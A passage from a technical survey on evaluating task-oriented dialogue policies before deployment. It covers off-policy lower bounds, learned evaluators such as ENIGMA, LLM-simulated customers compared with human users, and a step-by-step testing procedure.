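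The other limit is that a transition missing from the logs has zero probability in every draw. If the rare action succeeded in all five tries, every draw gives it a 100% success rate, so its interval has zero width. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure widens the interval to between 54% and nearly 100%, which includes the true rate. But in a model with 62 states, adding one imaginary transition to each state would outweigh ten real transitions, so developers have to decide which transitions are plausible.

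The intervals also treat transitions as independent observations, although they came from only 20 students. Each student's five dialogues share one reward, which depends on how much that student learned over the whole session. The data therefore contain 20 outcomes rather than 100, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

### Lower bounds that allow for selection

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) separates choosing a policy from testing it. Developers set a minimum value, such as the current policy's performance, and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. The algorithm searches for a policy using one fifth of the log, then computes a lower bound on its value from the other four fifths. If the bound is at least the minimum, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

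The test data are used to check only one candidate, because each additional candidate would raise the chance of accepting a bad policy. The search therefore has to predict which policy will pass. When data are scarce, it can also consider only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, using cross-validation to choose the new policy's share. In an equal mixture, an action that the old policy took 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70%, whatever the new policy does.

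Thomas and colleagues compute the lower bound from importance-weighted rewards in three ways. A *concentration inequality* makes no assumption about how these rewards are distributed. It caps very large weighted rewards to limit their influence, and capping can only lower the estimate. A *t-test* assumes the average weighted reward is normally distributed. A *bootstrap* draws 2,000 new samples from the log with replacement and uses the spread of their averages. The t-test and the bootstrap usually give tighter bounds, but their error rates can exceed the stated 5%.

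The tests used a small grid, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, and an advertising simulation based on a company's data. On the car task, approving an improvement took 900 recorded attempts with the concentration inequality, 400 with the inequality and cross-validation, and as few as 50 with the bootstrap. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6% of trials on the car task and in none on the other two.

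Dialogues with many choices can require far more data. Suppose again that a new policy succeeds 70% of the time, that each dialogue has ten two-way choices, and that developers want to show that the policy's success rate is above 60%. Under the concentration inequality, they need about 700,000 test dialogues if the old system chose at random, but about 1,600 if it made the new policy's choice 90% of the time. Conversations with the new policy would provide enough data after 150 dialogues, by Hoeffding's inequality.

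Hanna and colleagues tried to get useful bounds from smaller logs. Their procedure draws 2,000 new logs by sampling whole recorded sequences with replacement, estimates the policy's value from each, and takes the fifth percentile as the lower bound. One version estimates the value using a model of the environment trained on each new log, and another uses weighted doubly robust estimation. On the car task and a simulated course with cliffs, both gave bounds close to the true value with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling needed, as long as the model was of a suitable type.

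When the researchers fitted an unsuitable model to the cliff course, its lower bound settled too low, and more data did not correct it. In another task, the same kind of error could make the bound too high, which is more dangerous. Resampling can't reveal such an error, because the model fitted to each resampled log has the same fault. It also can't add outcomes missing from the log, so five successes in five tries again give a lower bound of 100%. On the car task, the researchers assumed that an untried action leaves the car where it is, which reduces the reward. Developers of a dialogue system could similarly assume that an untried action makes the call fail.

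Hanna and colleagues recommend the doubly robust version when developers don't know how good their model is, and the concentration inequality when they need a strict guarantee and have enough data. They suggest the model-based version when the new policy is deterministic, because so many importance weights are then zero, or when the old policy's action probabilities are unknown. These probabilities are often unknown for human agents, so developers who learn from human conversations may have to rely on a model alone to estimate the new policy's value.

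### Evaluators for whole conversations

In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) present ENIGMA, an evaluator that doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities. It trains a network to estimate the ratio

$$\zeta(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}$$

where $d^\pi$ is how often the new policy would reach a state and take an action, and $d^{\mathcal D}$ is how often the pair appears in the log. The estimated value is the average logged reward weighted by $\zeta$. The network learns these ratios from a consistency condition: the new policy's visits to each state must equal the flow into that state from earlier ones. To make this work for conversations of different lengths, the method pads them all to the same length and treats the end of one as the start of another.

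Here the state is the whole conversation history, so for a complete dialogue the exact ratio is the same product of action probabilities that importance sampling uses. ENIGMA can improve on importance sampling only because its network, which builds on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, gives similar conversations similar ratios. Where the log has gaps, its estimate therefore depends on which conversations the network treats as similar.

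In a flight-booking test, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 sales agents, producing 2,400 dialogues. Jiang and colleagues estimated each agent's score from the other 23 agents' dialogues and compared that estimate with the score from the agent's own dialogues. They ran a similar test with 29 chatbots and ten measures of conversation quality. The figures below are average correlations with people's scores. In the self-play comparison, a learned customer talked to the booking agents, while each chatbot talked to a copy of itself.

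| Test | ENIGMA | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| All booking agents | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| The better booking agents only | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Chatbots | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Chatbots, using 10% of the data | 0.73 | – |
| Chatbots, without data from similar ones | 0.65 | 0.36 |

These are strong results, but the test conditions favoured ENIGMA. All the agents in each test had learned by imitating the same collection of conversations, so the other agents' dialogues covered most of what the tested agent would do. The fall from 0.97 to 0.65 shows how much that coverage mattered. None of the agents had learned to maximise a reward, so the tests don't show whether ENIGMA would detect a policy that exploits estimation errors.

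Jiang and colleagues also found that conversations between people made poor test data for the booking agents. The human sellers almost always booked the right ticket, so their dialogues contained few of the agents' mistakes. For two agents, they tried fitting Q-values directly instead, but the estimates stayed near zero, probably because the only reward came at the end of each conversation.

Lubis and colleagues nevertheless used Q-values to evaluate systems on MultiWOZ. They train a *critic*, a network that estimates Q-values, much as in fitted Q evaluation. Its input is the recorded conversation so far, plus the new system's next reply. This avoids the context mismatch that affects corpus success. To keep the estimate cautious, they use the lowest of several computed with dropout.

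Across the four systems that users tried, the critic's values correlated with reported success at 0.755 and with users' ratings at 0.713, far more strongly than corpus success did. But this advantage depends on one system, AuGPT. Without it, the critic's correlation with reported success falls to about 0.46, close to the 0.48 for corpus success.

The critic's scale is also hard to interpret, since its values for these four systems ranged only from 49.0 to 52.5 while users' reported success ranged from 55% to 91%. The 95% margins on the critic's values are below 0.1, but they appear to reflect variation between test dialogues, not errors in the critic's training. The histories also all come from human clerks, so the critic has no recorded outcomes for the other situations a new system would reach through its own mistakes.

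In the same trial, a rule-based user simulator matched people's judgements more closely. The correlation between success with the simulator and success reported by users was 0.991. However, the simulator underestimated every system's success rate, predicting 83%, 45%, 40% and 26% for systems that achieved 91%, 63%, 63% and 55% with people. A simulator can therefore be useful for ranking systems even if it predicts their success rates poorly.

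### Language models as test users

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two groups have since made such comparisons on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. Both groups had people play the customer instead and kept the agent the same.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave more information at the start and complained less about errors, so the agent succeeded more often with them. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

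The gap was smaller for task outcomes alone. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute difference in success rate between simulated and human customers. The average was 9.6 percentage points with GPT-4o as the customer, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. With four models built specifically to imitate people, it ranged from 10.9 to 22.0 points. Suh and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning a simulator on real users made it better for training, so a model that imitates people well in one setting may not do so in another.

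Simulators were less reliable at rating the conversation. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness by 55%. Stronger models did not consistently simulate users more realistically, so developers can't assume that the newest model will be a better test. Phan and colleagues' results with leading commercial models support this conclusion.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

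The researchers then gave people 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels based on five simulated runs per task. American participants succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, close to the simulated average of 50%, but the errors within levels were large, averaging 15.1 percentage points. Participants succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks on which the simulated customers had always failed, and in 39.0% at tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

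Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers selected them. If simulated customers complete a task 20% of the time, they will still fail every run in a set of five about a third of the time. The measured rate of zero is then too low by chance, and a new set of simulated runs would also look better. Selection can't easily explain the gap at the 60% level, where people did much worse than the simulation predicted.

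The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English, with an average simulation error of 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded in 39.4% of attempts, with an average error of 20.3 points. A company that tested only with simulated customers could miss that a policy works badly for some callers.

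Both studies used paid participants with assigned tasks, who may be more patient than customers with problems of their own. Each also kept the agent fixed, so neither shows whether a simulator can identify the better of two policies. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes SimulatorArena, which addresses a related question by comparing ratings based on simulated users with ratings by people.

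Comparing policies is harder if the simulator depends on the old system's behaviour. Tennenholtz and colleagues measured this with simulators that followed a label assigned after the logged conversation ended. When these simulators talked to unfamiliar assistants, the variance in the total number of words per user was 1.8 times the variance for human users in two-turn conversations and 7.2 times in conversations of six turns or more. For simulators given a state updated at each turn and a description of the assistant, the ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.07. Developers should therefore check a simulator's behaviour with several systems, including some absent from its training data.

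### An order of checks

Suppose a company has 20,000 logged dialogues in which its system succeeded 65% of the time, and a learner that may produce a better policy. Before training, the company should set aside test data that neither the learner nor the developers use to make any decision, including which state, penalty or stopping point to choose. It should divide the log by customer, because conversations with the same person are not independent. It would keep 4,000 dialogues for learning and 16,000 for testing if it followed Thomas and colleagues' proportions. A learner that needs more data could take a larger share, but this would weaken the test.

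The next check is coverage. For each decision on which the old and new policies differ, the developers should count the logged examples of the new action and the number of customers they came from. They can also compute the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted dialogues that would be as informative as the weighted ones. With ten two-way choices per dialogue, 16,000 test dialogues have an effective sample size of about 5,600 if the old system made the new policy's choice 90% of the time, but only about 16 if it chose at random. If the effective sample size is small, the log contains too little relevant data to evaluate the new policy, and the developers should change the policy or collect more suitable data before spending time on better estimators.

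If coverage is good enough, the company can compute a lower bound on the new policy's value and compare it with the old system's 65%. Suppose the estimate is 70%. With the 90% agreement, the concentration inequality gives a lower bound of about 67%, so the policy passes. With random logged choices, the bound is below zero and the test is uninformative. The 5% chance of error applies to each test, so a company that tests a new policy every month could have a much larger chance of approving at least one bad policy in a year. A simulator that was not used in training can help find faults, but a policy that fails the lower-bound test should not be approved because it does well in the simulator.

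The last check is a limited trial in which customers are randomly assigned to the old or new policy. Developers can begin with a few hundred conversations and read them for serious mistakes. If none of 300 independent conversations contains a particular kind of mistake, its true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing an improvement takes more conversations, about 1,400 with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 65% to 70%. The company should measure success by whether the system solved the customer's problem, not by whether the ticket closed. During the trial, the system can also choose at random between a few acceptable actions and record the probability of each choice, so that the company can reuse the conversations to test later policies.
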